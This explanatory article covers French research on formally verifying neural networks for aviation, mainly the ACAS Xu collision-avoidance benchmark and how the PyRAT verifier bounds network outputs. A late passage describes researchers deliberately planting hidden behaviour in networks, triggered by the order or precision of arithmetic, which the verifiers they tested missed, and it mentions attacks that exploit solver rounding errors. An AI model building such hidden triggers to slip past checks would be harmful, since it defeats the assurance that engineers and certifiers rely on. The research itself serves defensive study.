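# French research institutes and the verification of neural networks for aerospace and defence

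## Which French institutes verify neural networks, and what does a proof about one say?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software does what its designers require. Engineers have long applied it to conventional programs in aircraft, trains and power plants. Over roughly the last decade, researchers have extended it to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data during training rather than rules written by a programmer. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a stated property holds for every input in a given set, or to find a counterexample, an input for which the property fails.

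Much of the French work happens in institutes that are somewhere between a university and a company, and a large part of it is aimed at aviation.

### Who does what

CEA List, near Paris, is the digital-technology institute of the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energy commission, and develops technology for industry. It builds PyRAT, a neural network verifier. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) dates the start of that work to 2019. CEA List also builds CAISAR, a platform that turns a high-level requirement into queries for many verifiers. The motive for this work predates neural networks. CEA-List's page *Verification of neural networks* cites railways and nuclear plants as places where nobody should run software without strong grounds for trusting it.

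ONERA, the state's aerospace research laboratory, answers to the Ministry of the Armed Forces and works on civil and military aircraft. IRT Saint Exupéry, in Toulouse, is a technological research institute where the state and companies share projects and costs. It works on aeronautics, space and embedded systems. IRT SystemX, an institute of the same type on the Saclay plateau south of Paris, works on digital engineering and coordinated Confiance.ai, a national programme on trustworthy AI for industry. ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, is a university-based institute that the state set up under its national AI plan to bring together academic researchers and local industry. The aircraft manufacturer Airbus is the main industrial partner in Toulouse. It contributes engineers and problems to work on, and it would defend a finished design before a certification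 authority.

The Toulouse organisations overlap heavily. ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023), a set of slides from a research chair on certification, lists members from ONERA, Airbus, the engineering company CS and two local computer science laboratories, LAAS and IRIT. Mélanie Ducoffe developed Airbus's own verifier, DecoMon, which the company released as open source. IRT Saint Exupéry set up a working group on certification inside DEEL, a project on dependable machine learning, whose white paper is *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. In the slides *DEEL AI Certification workgroup* (2022), Claire Pagetti of ONERA said the group's problem was that existing certification standards do not address products built by machine learning, especially the learning phase.

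Broadly, CEA List writes general-purpose tools and looks for users, while the Toulouse group starts from an aircraft function and asks what evidence an authority would accept for it, using whichever verifier suits the task.

### The running example: ACAS Xu

Nearly everyone in this field tests ideas on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft developed by a committee of the American standards body RTCA. It chooses among five advisories for horizontal manoeuvres: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

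The original design is a lookup table. Its designers compute a score offline for every advisory at every combination of discretised values, and in flight the system looks up the entry nearest to the current situation. The table is too big for the computers already certified for aircraft, so a group at Stanford trained neural networks to imitate it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that became the standard test case. It has one network for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, 45 in total. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs a score for each of the five advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

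Published accounts disagree on the size of the table these networks replace, apparently because there are two sets of tables. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) is the primary source for the networks' training data. The full table took hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen thinned it by a factor of 180 to 120 million states with five scores each, which is 600 million numbers and "over 2GB". The Stanford networks replace this thinned table. The 4 GB figure, which appears in ANITI's slides, fits the tables of the later, certified system. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) use those tables in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. There are five, one for each previous advisory, and each has nearly 90 million states and takes 944 MB, for a total of about 4.7 GB. "From 4 GB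 to 3 MB" therefore compares the networks with tables they were not trained on.

The networks are far smaller than either table. Each has 300 units in six hidden layers of 50, and 13,305 parameters in total. At four bytes per parameter, one network takes up 53 KB and all 45 take up 2.4 MB.

### What a property is

All 45 are feedforward ReLU networks. "Feedforward" means that data pass through the layers in one direction, with no loops. Each hidden layer multiplies the values it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies the function ReLU to every result:

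$$h_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$$

Here $h_0$ is the input. The last layer omits the ReLU, and its result is the output $N(x)$. Everything except the ReLU is linear. The ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, and all the difficulty that follows comes from these two modes.

A safety property pairs a set of inputs $X$ with a set of acceptable outputs $Y$. The property holds if every input in $X$ gives an output in $Y$, or $N(X) \subseteq Y$ for short. Property 1 of the ten that Katz and colleagues wrote for ACAS Xu shows what this looks like in practice. Its informal version is that a distant and much slower intruder should not worry the system. Its formal version is:

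- distance at least 55947.691 feet (about 17 km)
- own speed at least 1145 feet per second (about 349 m/s)
- intruder speed at most 60 feet per second (about 18 m/s)
- then the score for clear of conflict is at most 1500.

The two angles are unrestricted, so $X$ covers intruders in every direction and on every heading. The output condition is weaker than the informal sentence suggests, because it caps one score without requiring that score to be the lowest of the five. A network could therefore satisfy property 1 for every input in $X$ and still output a turn command.

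The other common kind of property needs no knowledge of what the inputs mean. Take one input $x_0$ and a size $\epsilon$. Local robustness is the claim that no change smaller than $\epsilon$ to any component of $x_0$ alters the network's answer:

$$\forall x' \text{ with } \|x' - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon: \quad \arg\max_i N(x')_i = \arg\max_i N(x_0)_i$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single component, and $\arg\max$ picks the output with the highest value (for ACAS Xu it would be the lowest). Local robustness is again a safety property, with a small box around $x_0$ as $X$. Katz and colleagues tested it at five arbitrary points of one ACAS Xu network. Around the first point, they proved that the advisory could not change within 0.025 and found that it could change within 0.05. The formula does not check whether the answer at $x_0$ is right, so a network that gives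 the same wrong advisory throughout the box is still locally robust there.

An engineer usually gives a verifier such a question as two files. One, in ONNX (the Open Neural Network Exchange format), holds the network's layers and weights. The other, in VNN-LIB, which derives from a language for logic solvers, holds the property. Lemesle and colleagues list PyRAT among many verifiers that accept both formats, which makes it possible to compare several verifiers on the same problem. But VNN-LIB has a very limited vocabulary. In VNN-LIB, property 1 is a handful of inequalities between numbered inputs, numbered outputs and constants, with no terms such as "intruder" or "distance". CEA-List describes a wide gap between what people can specify formally and what verifiers accept, and CAISAR is its attempt to close that gap.

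### Why testing does not settle it, and why proof is expensive

One failing test refutes a property, but no number of passing tests can prove it, because the network also accepts all the inputs between those tested. The lookup table has an advantage over the network that replaces it because its entries are finite in number, and Boniol and colleagues could check their compressed version against every one. A network with five inputs stored as 32-bit numbers has up to $2^{160}$ input combinations, around $10^{48}$. Katz and colleagues mention an earlier campaign of 1.5 million simulated encounters and judge it insufficient for this reason.

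The alternative is to reason about all inputs at once. If each ReLU is fixed in one of its two modes, the network becomes a single linear function, and linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can decide whether any input with that pattern of modes breaks the property. But 300 ReLUs can have up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is too many to check one by one.

Katz and colleagues argued that no general shortcut is likely, by showing that the question "is there a counterexample?" is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but that a fast method of finding one in every case would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their argument turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. In 3-SAT one looks for true-or-false values that satisfy many clauses of the form "a or b or c" at once. With 1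 for true and 0 for false, the expression

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - (a + b + c))$$

equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise, and a network can compute it with one ReLU. Add up the results for all $n$ clauses, and the total can reach $n$ only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches $n$ would solve 3-SAT quickly as well.

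In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired flaws in both halves of the published proof. One half must force the network's inputs, which are real numbers, towards 0 or 1. For each input $x$, it requires $\max(0, \epsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \epsilon)$ to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$, for a very small $\epsilon$. At $x = 0.5$ the sum is 0, which is allowed, so the condition does not do this. The theorem still holds, and the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as 3-SAT) even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so making networks shallower does not remove the difficulty. They also showed that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

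NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and typical cases are easier. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, starts without fixing any modes and splits on a ReLU only when it can't make progress otherwise. They often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, all the others had only one possible mode left. Even so, the 41 successful proofs of property 1 took 394,517 seconds (about 110 hours) on networks that are tiny by current standards. PyRAT uses abstract interpretation, which computes a simple set guaranteed to contain every reachable output, rather than the exact set. This is much faster, but the set can be too loose to decide the question, in which case PyRAT returns "unknown".

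### Ten properties, and what they leave out

The ten ACAS Xu properties became the field's shared benchmark, so all of them are listed here with their results. The last column gives the previous advisories whose lookup table violates each property. It comes from Boniol and colleagues, who checked the same list nine years later on the certified lookup tables themselves.

| | Property | Networks checked | Reluplex result (2017) | Violating tables (2026) |
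|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for clear of conflict at most 1500 | 45 | proved on 41, timeout on 4 | clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | proved on 1, violated on 35 | clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | proved | none |
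| 4 | Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly: never clear of conflict | 42 | proved | none |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | weak right, strong right |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | none |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | weak left, weak right |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previously weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated | none |
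| 9 | Intruder nearby, previously weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | none |
| 10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | none |

Six of the ten properties each concern a single network, so a proof of property 5 covers only one of the 45 networks. The proofs also use ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error, but they say this does not guarantee that the method is sound (that it never declares a false property proved).

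The violations are more instructive than the proofs. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault, since the network departed from the table it was supposed to imitate, and the plan was to retrain it. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the team decided that the property was too strict and the networks' behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The 2026 check suggests that property 1 may also be too strict, since it fails on three of the five certified tables. However, Boniol and colleagues use diagrams that record only the winning advisory, while properties 1 and 2 are about scores, so they must have tested some restatement in terms of advisories. They report that every counterexample is a genuine violation in the tables. If so, a faithful imitation of the certified system should fail property 1, which researchers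 have spent years proving about networks that imitate that system.

Proving the ten properties does not show that the networks agree with the table. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the certified tables entry by entry. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99% of states where the tables give clear of conflict, but in only 57 to 70% of states where they order a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94% for turns, but for a single network measured against their own table, so part of the gap probably comes from the change of table. The ten properties leave plenty of room for disagreement in any case, because all but property 7 cover only a small part of the input space. Property 7 spans nearly all of it for one network, but Reluplex could not decide that property.

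The ten properties also cover only single decisions, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft move between them. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes the lack of any proof that the 45 networks prevent a collision from every starting position.

A much stronger property can be stated for ACAS Xu, because the table is a complete specification. Lemesle and colleagues write it as a requirement that the network's decision always be among those the table allows. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* describes a design by Airbus and its partners that relies on this property, with a conventional fallback wherever the proof fails. Few other applications come with such a table. A camera on an aircraft or a car delivers an array of pixel values, and the property an engineer wants is "if there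 is a pedestrian in the image, the network reports one". No one knows how to write the first half of that sentence as a condition on pixels, and if someone could, there would be little need for the network. Lemesle and colleagues call the definition an open question that simulators or image generators may one day help answer, and for now they use local robustness around particular images. A verifier can then prove that small changes to one photograph of a pedestrian do not change the network's answer, but the proof does not extend to other photographs.

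## How does PyRAT bound everything a network can output?

PyRAT cannot run a network on $2^{160}$ inputs one at a time, so it runs the network on the whole set. It starts from the input set in the property, computes where the first layer sends that set, and repeats this for each layer until it reaches the output. The exact set would soon become too complicated to store, because each ReLU can fold it, so PyRAT uses abstract interpretation, which works with larger, simpler sets that contain it. The method comes from the analysis of conventional software. Lemesle and colleagues note that a network lacks two of the usual difficulties, loops and memory allocation, but has enormous matrices.

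### Four steps from inputs to a verdict

1. Choose an abstract domain, which is the family of simple sets that the analysis may use. An abstraction function $\alpha$ turns a set of points into a member of the domain that contains it. A concretisation function $\gamma$ goes the other way and gives the points that a member of the domain stands for.
2. Give each layer $N_j$ a safe abstract version $N_j^\sharp$. "Safe" means that if a point lies in the abstract set before the layer, the layer's true output for that point lies in the abstract set after it.
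3. Start from $\alpha(X)$, where $X$ is the input set, and apply the abstract layers in order.
4. Compare the final set with $Y$, the set of acceptable outputs.

Because every step keeps all the true points inside the set, so does the whole chain:

$$N(X) \subseteq \gamma(N^\sharp(\alpha(X)))$$

If the set on the right lies entirely within $Y$, the property holds for every input in $X$. If it lies entirely outside $Y$, the property is false and any input in $X$ is a counterexample. If it lies partly inside $Y$, as CEA's *PyRAT sails out of the blue to verify your neural networks* explains, PyRAT cannot reach a conclusion, because the part outside $Y$ may consist of points that the network never produces.

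The practical question is therefore how much larger the computed set is. A small calculation shows how the answer depends on the domain. Take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between -1 and 1, and compute

$$s = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 0.5\,s$$

This gives $z = 0.5s$ for positive $s$ and $z = -0.5s$ for negative $s$, so $z$ is always half the absolute value of $s$. Since $s$ runs from -2 to 2, the true range of $z$ is $[0, 1]$. Suppose the property to prove is that $z$ never exceeds 2.

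### Boxes

The simplest domain, and the first that PyRAT's developers implemented, is the box: one interval for each quantity, with no information about how the quantities are related. The rules of interval arithmetic are short:

$$[a,b] + [c,d] = [a+c,\ b+d], \qquad -[a,b] = [-b,-a], \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}([a,b]) = [\max(0,a), \max(0,b)]$$

Multiplying an interval by a weight multiplies both ends, and a negative weight also swaps them. To find the lower bound of a weighted sum, PyRAT therefore multiplies positive weights by the lower bounds of their inputs and negative weights by the upper bounds. It does the reverse for the upper bound. The whole analysis takes about twice as much computation as running the network once.

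Interval arithmetic loses precision even on $x - x$, because it treats the two occurrences of $x$ as if they could take different values. If $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, the rules give $[-1,1] + [-1,1] = [-2,2]$, although the answer is always 0.

The same thing happens to $z$. The box for $s$ is $[-2,2]$ and the box for $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ is $[0,2]$, both exact. The box for $-0.5s$ is $[-1,1]$. Adding the boxes for $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ and $-0.5s$ gives $[-1,3]$, which is four times as wide as the true range, so the property "at most 2" remains undecided. $z$ could reach 3 only if $s$ were 2 in one term and -2 in the other. In a real network, every unit in a layer takes the same inputs from the layer before, so this loss of precision recurs at every layer and accumulates.

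### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of the relations that a box discards. It writes every quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise symbols, each of which can be anything from -1 to 1:

$$x_i = \beta_i + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{i,j}\, e_j, \qquad e_j \in [-1, 1]$$

The numbers $\beta_i$ are the centre and the weights $\alpha_{i,j}$ are the generators. An intruder speed between 0 and 60 feet per second becomes $30 + 30e$. The lower and upper bounds of the interval are $\beta_i$ minus and plus the sum of the absolute values of the generators, reached when every symbol takes whichever end of its range makes the total smallest or largest.

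Two quantities that share a symbol vary together, so if $x = e_1$, then $x - x = e_1 - e_1 = 0$. Multiplying a zonotope by a weight matrix and adding constants gives another zonotope with no loss of precision, because the layer only has to transform the centre and the generators. All the imprecision in the analysis of the ACAS Xu networks therefore comes from the 300 ReLUs.

Let $l$ and $u$ be the lower and upper bounds on a ReLU's input. If $l$ is positive or $u$ is negative, the ReLU is linear over its whole input range, and the zonotope stays exact. A ReLU is unstable if its input can be either negative or positive within the set analysed. A zonotope cannot represent an unstable ReLU exactly because the function's graph bends at 0.

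PyRAT encloses the graph between two parallel lines. The upper one joins the two ends of the graph, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. Its slope and its height at 0 are

$$a = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad b = -\frac{ul}{u-l}$$

The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. Everything between them lies within $b/2$ of a middle line, so PyRAT writes the ReLU's output as

$$y = a x + \frac{b}{2} + \frac{b}{2}\, e_{\text{new}}$$

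where $e_{\text{new}}$ is a noise symbol that appears nowhere else. It stands for the unknown position between the two lines.

This construction comes from DeepZ, a verifier built at ETH Zurich. In 2018 Singh, Gehr and colleagues showed in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* which pair of parallel lines enclosing the graph leaves the smallest area between them. For slopes $a$ below $u/(u-l)$, the area is $(1-a)\,u\,(u-l)$, which shrinks as the slope rises. For slopes above it, the area is $a\,(-l)\,(u-l)$, which grows, so the minimum is at $u/(u-l)$. With this abstraction and a single pass per image, DeepZ proved local robustness at $\epsilon = 0.1$ for 97% of the test images, in 133 seconds on average, on a digit-recognition network with 88,500 hidden units that had been specially trained for robustness.

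In the example, $x_1 = e_1$ and $x_2 = e_2$, so $s = e_1 + e_2$, with $l = -2$ and $u = 2$. The slope is $a = 0.5$ and the offset is $b = 1$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) \to 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_2 + 0.5 + 0.5e_3$$

Subtracting $0.5s = 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_2$ removes the first two terms and leaves $z = 0.5 + 0.5e_3$. So $z$ lies in $[0,1]$, which is its exact range, and this proves the property.

But the zonotope for $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ alone gives a looser range than the box. Its centre is 0.5 and its generators add up to 1.5, so its range is $[-1, 2]$, which includes negative values that no ReLU can output. The box gives $[0, 2]$. PyRAT therefore runs the box domain alongside the others by default and intersects the results after each ReLU. Suppose the next layer adds 0.5 to this value and applies another ReLU. With the zonotope alone, the lower bound on that ReLU's input is -0.5, so the ReLU looks unstable. With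 the box's bound, the input is at least 0.5 and the second ReLU is exact.

| | Range for ReLU(s) | Range for z |
|---|---|---|
| Box | [0, 2] | [-1, 3] |
| Zonotope | [-1, 2] | [0, 1] |
| Both, intersected | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |
| True range | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |

The zonotope is exact in this example because the 0.5 in the definition of $z$ happens to equal the slope of the abstraction. With 0.3 instead, the result $w = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 0.3s$ has a true range of $[0, 1.4]$, while the zonotope gives $[-0.4, 1.4]$ and the box gives $[-0.6, 2.6]$. The zonotope's bounds are still much tighter than the box's, but they are too loose to prove a property such as "$w$ is never negative".

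The input symbols remain in the formulas through to the output, so the result contains information about individual inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, a 2026 paper on proving robustness for all inputs rather than around chosen ones, relies on fixing some symbols at particular values, which leaves a smaller zonotope. For instance, when $e_1 = e_2 = 0.5$, $s$ is 1 and the formula for $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ becomes $1 + 0.5e_3$, which ranges over $[0.5, 1.5]$, while the true value is 1.

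PyRAT handles smooth activation functions the same way. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, it draws the straight line between the curve's two end points, finds where the curve is furthest above and below that line, and widens the line into a strip that covers both points. Since the curve is never straight, every sigmoid adds a noise symbol, whereas a ReLU adds one only if it is unstable.

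### Too many symbols

A zonotope analysis of an ACAS Xu network starts with five noise symbols and may finish with 305. In a large image network there can be tens of thousands, and the computation needed for each operation grows at least in proportion to the number of symbols times the number of quantities. Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ slowed down as $\epsilon$ increased, because a larger input set makes more ReLUs unstable, which adds more symbols.

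PyRAT merges symbols when their number passes a limit that the user can set. The merged expressions must still cover every combination of values that the originals allowed. Suppose $s = e_1 + e_2$ and $t = e_1 - e_2$, and both symbols have to be replaced. Replacing both sums with $2e'$ would be wrong, because it would force $s$ and $t$ to be equal, while $s$ can be 2 when $t$ is 0. One safe choice is a separate new symbol for each, $s = 2e'$ and $t = 2e''$. This keeps the range of each but loses the relation between them, so the sum $s + t$, which is really $2e_1$ and lies in $[-2,2]$, now appears to lie in $[-4,4]$. Merging every symbol in this way would turn the zonotope back into a box. To keep the loss small, PyRAT uses published criteria to choose which symbols to merge.

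### Constrained zonotopes

The strip around an unstable ReLU contains points that are obviously impossible. The output of a ReLU is never below 0 and never below its input. A constrained zonotope adds these two facts, $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge x$, for every unstable ReLU. Since $x$ and $y$ are both sums of noise symbols, each fact becomes a linear inequality on the symbols:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} A_{k,j}\, e_j + d_k \ge 0$$

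The two inequalities cut the strip down to a triangle with corners at $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$, which has half the strip's area. All the quantities in the analysis share the same constraints, so a constraint on one ReLU can tighten the bounds on another.

Because the symbols must now satisfy all the constraints at once, adding up absolute values is no longer enough to read off an interval, and finding the smallest value of a quantity becomes an optimisation problem. Off-the-shelf solvers could handle it, but Lemesle and colleagues avoid them because they slow down badly on large networks and often handle rounding errors poorly.

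PyRAT uses a classical trick instead, the Lagrangian dual. Pick a multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$ for each constraint, and subtract each constraint's left-hand side, times its multiplier, from the quantity to be minimised. Wherever the constraints hold, the amounts subtracted are zero or positive, so the new expression is never larger than the original. Its minimum is therefore a valid lower bound. The bound stays valid if the minimum is taken over all values of the symbols between -1 and 1, including those that break the constraints, because searching a larger set can only make a minimum smaller. And over that larger set the minimum is easy, since the expression is again a plain weighted sum:

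$$\beta - \sum_{k} \lambda_k d_k - \sum_{j} \Big|\, \alpha_j - \sum_k \lambda_k A_{k,j} \Big|$$

This argument holds for any non-negative multipliers. A negative multiplier would add to the expression instead of subtracting from it, and the result could be above the true minimum.

In the example above, $w = y - 0.3s$, where $y$ stands for $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ and satisfies the constraints $y \ge 0$ and $y - s \ge 0$.

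- With both multipliers at 0, the bound is the ordinary zonotope's, -0.4.
- With 1 and 0, subtracting $y$ leaves $-0.3s$, whose minimum is -0.6. This is valid but worse.
- With 0.7 and 0.3, subtracting $0.7y$ and $0.3(y - s)$ leaves exactly 0. The bound is 0, which is the true minimum.

The choice of multipliers affects only how tight the bound is. PyRAT searches for good ones with gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step method used to train neural networks, and it can stop at any point and still have a correct bound. Because the problem is linear, the best multipliers give the exact minimum over the constrained zonotope. This minimum can still be lower than the network's true minimum, because the triangle is larger than the bent line it encloses.

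### Hybrid zonotopes

Hybrid zonotopes can eliminate the triangle as well. On $[-2,2]$ the graph of the ReLU consists of two segments, one from $(-2,0)$ to $(0,0)$ and one from $(0,0)$ to $(2,2)$. Each segment is a zonotope with one symbol. A hybrid zonotope adds binary symbols, which can only be -1 or 1, and one of these is enough to choose between the two segments. A hybrid zonotope with $m_b$ binary symbols is a union of up to $2^{m_b}$ constrained zonotopes.

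If $e$ is the position along the segment and $c$ is the binary symbol, the graph is $x = c + e$ and $y = (1+c)(1+e)/2$. The second formula multiplies two symbols, which the domain does not allow, so extra continuous symbols and equality constraints produce the same effect without a product. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) uses four continuous symbols, one binary symbol and three constraints per ReLU, and PyRAT's version needs the same number of each.

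For one ACAS Xu network, that makes 1,200 continuous symbols, 300 binary ones and 900 constraints, which is quite modest. The description is exact, and an engineer can in principle build it once and reuse it for many input sets. Using it is harder, because finding the largest output is a mixed-integer linear programming problem, that is, a linear optimisation in which some variables may take only two values. A solver may have to search through the $2^{300}$ combinations of ReLU modes, although a good one will rule out most of them without checking each. Lemesle and colleagues say that the approach works only on small networks for now.

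Hybrid zonotopes also bring back the solvers that PyRAT avoids for constrained zonotopes. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) cites earlier work in which Zombori and colleagues attacked verifiers by exploiting the numerical errors of mixed-integer solvers. A proof by hybrid zonotope is exact in theory, but such errors in the solver could make it wrong.

PyRAT has other domains, including polynomial zonotopes and a version of the polytopes that the verifier DeepPoly uses. When none of them settles a property in one pass, PyRAT splits the problem and tries again on the pieces.

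### Rewriting the network first

Some of the precision comes from changes that PyRAT makes to the network before the analysis begins. Many properties, local robustness among them, compare one output score with another. Bounding the scores separately wastes what the zonotope knows about them. Lemesle and colleagues give an example in which the property is $y_0 \le y_1$ and the analysis ends with

$$y_0 = 3e_0 + 2e_1 - 2, \qquad y_1 = e_0 + 2e_1$$

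Taken separately, $y_0$ lies in $[-7,3]$ and $y_1$ in $[-3,3]$. These intervals overlap, so they don't prove the property. The difference $y_0 - y_1 = 2e_0 - 2$ lies in $[-4,0]$, so the property holds. PyRAT therefore adds a linear layer to the end of the network to compute the differences, and rewrites the property in terms of them.

PyRAT's team reports that its relational zonotopic domains can also handle properties that refer to more than one network, which VNN-LIB has allowed since version 2.0, released in 2026. If two networks read the same input, their outputs can share noise symbols, so the bounds on the difference between those outputs can be much tighter than bounds computed from their separate ranges.

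Another rewrite concerns max-pooling, a layer common in image networks that replaces a small patch of values with the largest one. An existing tool, DNNV, already expressed the maximum of two numbers through ReLUs, which verifiers handle well:

$$\max(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-b)$$

The maximum of two values can be written with three ReLUs, as $\max(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-b)$. The last two terms always add up to $b$, but a zonotope analysis abstracts each separately, which adds two noise symbols. If $b$ lies in $[-1,1]$, the two symbols together introduce an error of up to 0.5 in either direction. PyRAT instead uses $\max(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + b$, which needs one ReLU and a third less computation in the preceding linear layer. For a larger patch, it repeats the operation on pairs.

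PyRAT also drops layers that cannot affect the verdict, such as a final softmax, which rescales the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

### Rounding errors, and why the GPU matters

All of this assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of each operation. Szász and colleagues give the example of $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ in double precision with rounding downwards. Working from left to right, the computer gets 0, because $2^{53} + 1$ has too many digits to store. If it calculates $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ instead, it gets 1.

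Errors of this kind inside a verifier can make it report a false property as proved. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took a trained network that a complete verifier had reported as robust around certain inputs and found inputs that contradicted this result. They also designed a network for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

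PyRAT guards against rounding errors by representing every number as a pair, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. In the example above, the sum $2^{53} + 1$ becomes the range from $2^{53}$ to $2^{53} + 2$, the nearest numbers that double precision can store. After the subtraction, the range is $[0,2]$, which is wide but contains the true answer, 1. DeepZ used the same principle, with a small interval in place of every centre and generator. This rounding enlarges the sets slightly at each step and slows the analysis, so PyRAT lets users switch it off.

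The mode works only on an ordinary processor (CPU). PyRAT can also run on a graphics processor (GPU), which is much faster for large networks, but it cannot control the direction of rounding there, so GPU results lack the guarantee that CPU results have. The rounding error is usually tiny and is unlikely to affect a property that holds by a wide margin.

This is a limit of PyRAT's implementation rather than of GPUs. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Serre, Müller and colleagues) describes GPUPoly, a verifier that uses custom GPU functions to preserve floating-point soundness.

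PyRAT's entries in VNN-COMP, the annual international competition of neural network verifiers, illustrate the trade-off. In 2025 PyRAT ran on a machine with no GPU, and its team claimed floating-point soundness without qualification (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026 the team chose a machine with a GPU and claimed "floating-point soundness on CPU" (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). That machine also had 32 virtual CPUs, so some of the 2026 analyses may still have used the sound mode.

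Rounding affects refutations as well as proofs. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by less than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that two opposite answers could then both count as correct, if one verifier proved the original property and another refuted the slightly relaxed one. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output satisfies them only to within $10^{-4}$, the answer is not penalised, but it no longer counts against a verifier that reports a proof.

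Even when PyRAT rounds perfectly, its guarantee covers the network as a mathematical function on real numbers, whereas an aircraft would carry a program that computes in floating point. Szász and colleagues prove that bounds on the function do not necessarily hold for the program. With their numbers, a verifier that evaluates $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ in that order gets the correct range $[1,1]$, because no step needs rounding. If the deployed program adds the same three numbers in a different order, it can output 0, which is outside the proven range. PyRAT's max-pooling rewrite has the same problem: $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + b$ equals $\max(a,b)$ for real numbers, but with $a = 1$ and $b = -2^{53}$ a computer using double precision gets 0 instead of 1.

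Such numbers are far larger than any in an ordinary network, but an attacker can insert them. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular order of operations or precision, and none of the verifiers they tested detected it. Because they sabotaged these networks deliberately, the result is weak evidence of how often a network nobody has tampered with would go outside its proven bounds by accident.

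Interval analysis can also bound the deployed program if the order and format of its operations are known, but the ONNX file that PyRAT reads does not specify them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes this problem and the alternative of verifying the network's C code, which turns the task into ordinary software verification. Szász and colleagues mention another option, fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit. The networks in the Airbus collision-avoidance design are closer to this, since they do most of their arithmetic on 8-bit integers. PyRAT has a separate abstraction for the steps that convert between integers and floating-point numbers.

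## What does PyRAT do when one analysis is not enough?

In tests by Lemesle and colleagues, PyRAT settled only 17 of 186 ACAS Xu problems with a single pass through the network using plain zonotopes and a quick search for counterexamples. To settle the rest, PyRAT splits each problem into smaller ones and analyses those.

### Four answers

PyRAT ends every run with one of four answers:

- **True:** the property holds for every input in the set.
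- **False:** the property fails, and PyRAT supplies a counterexample.
- **Unknown:** the analysis finished, but its bounds were too loose to decide.
- **Timeout:** the time limit passed before PyRAT reached a decision.

A safe network and a faulty one can both produce an "unknown" or "timeout" result, so an engineer has to treat either result as a lack of proof.

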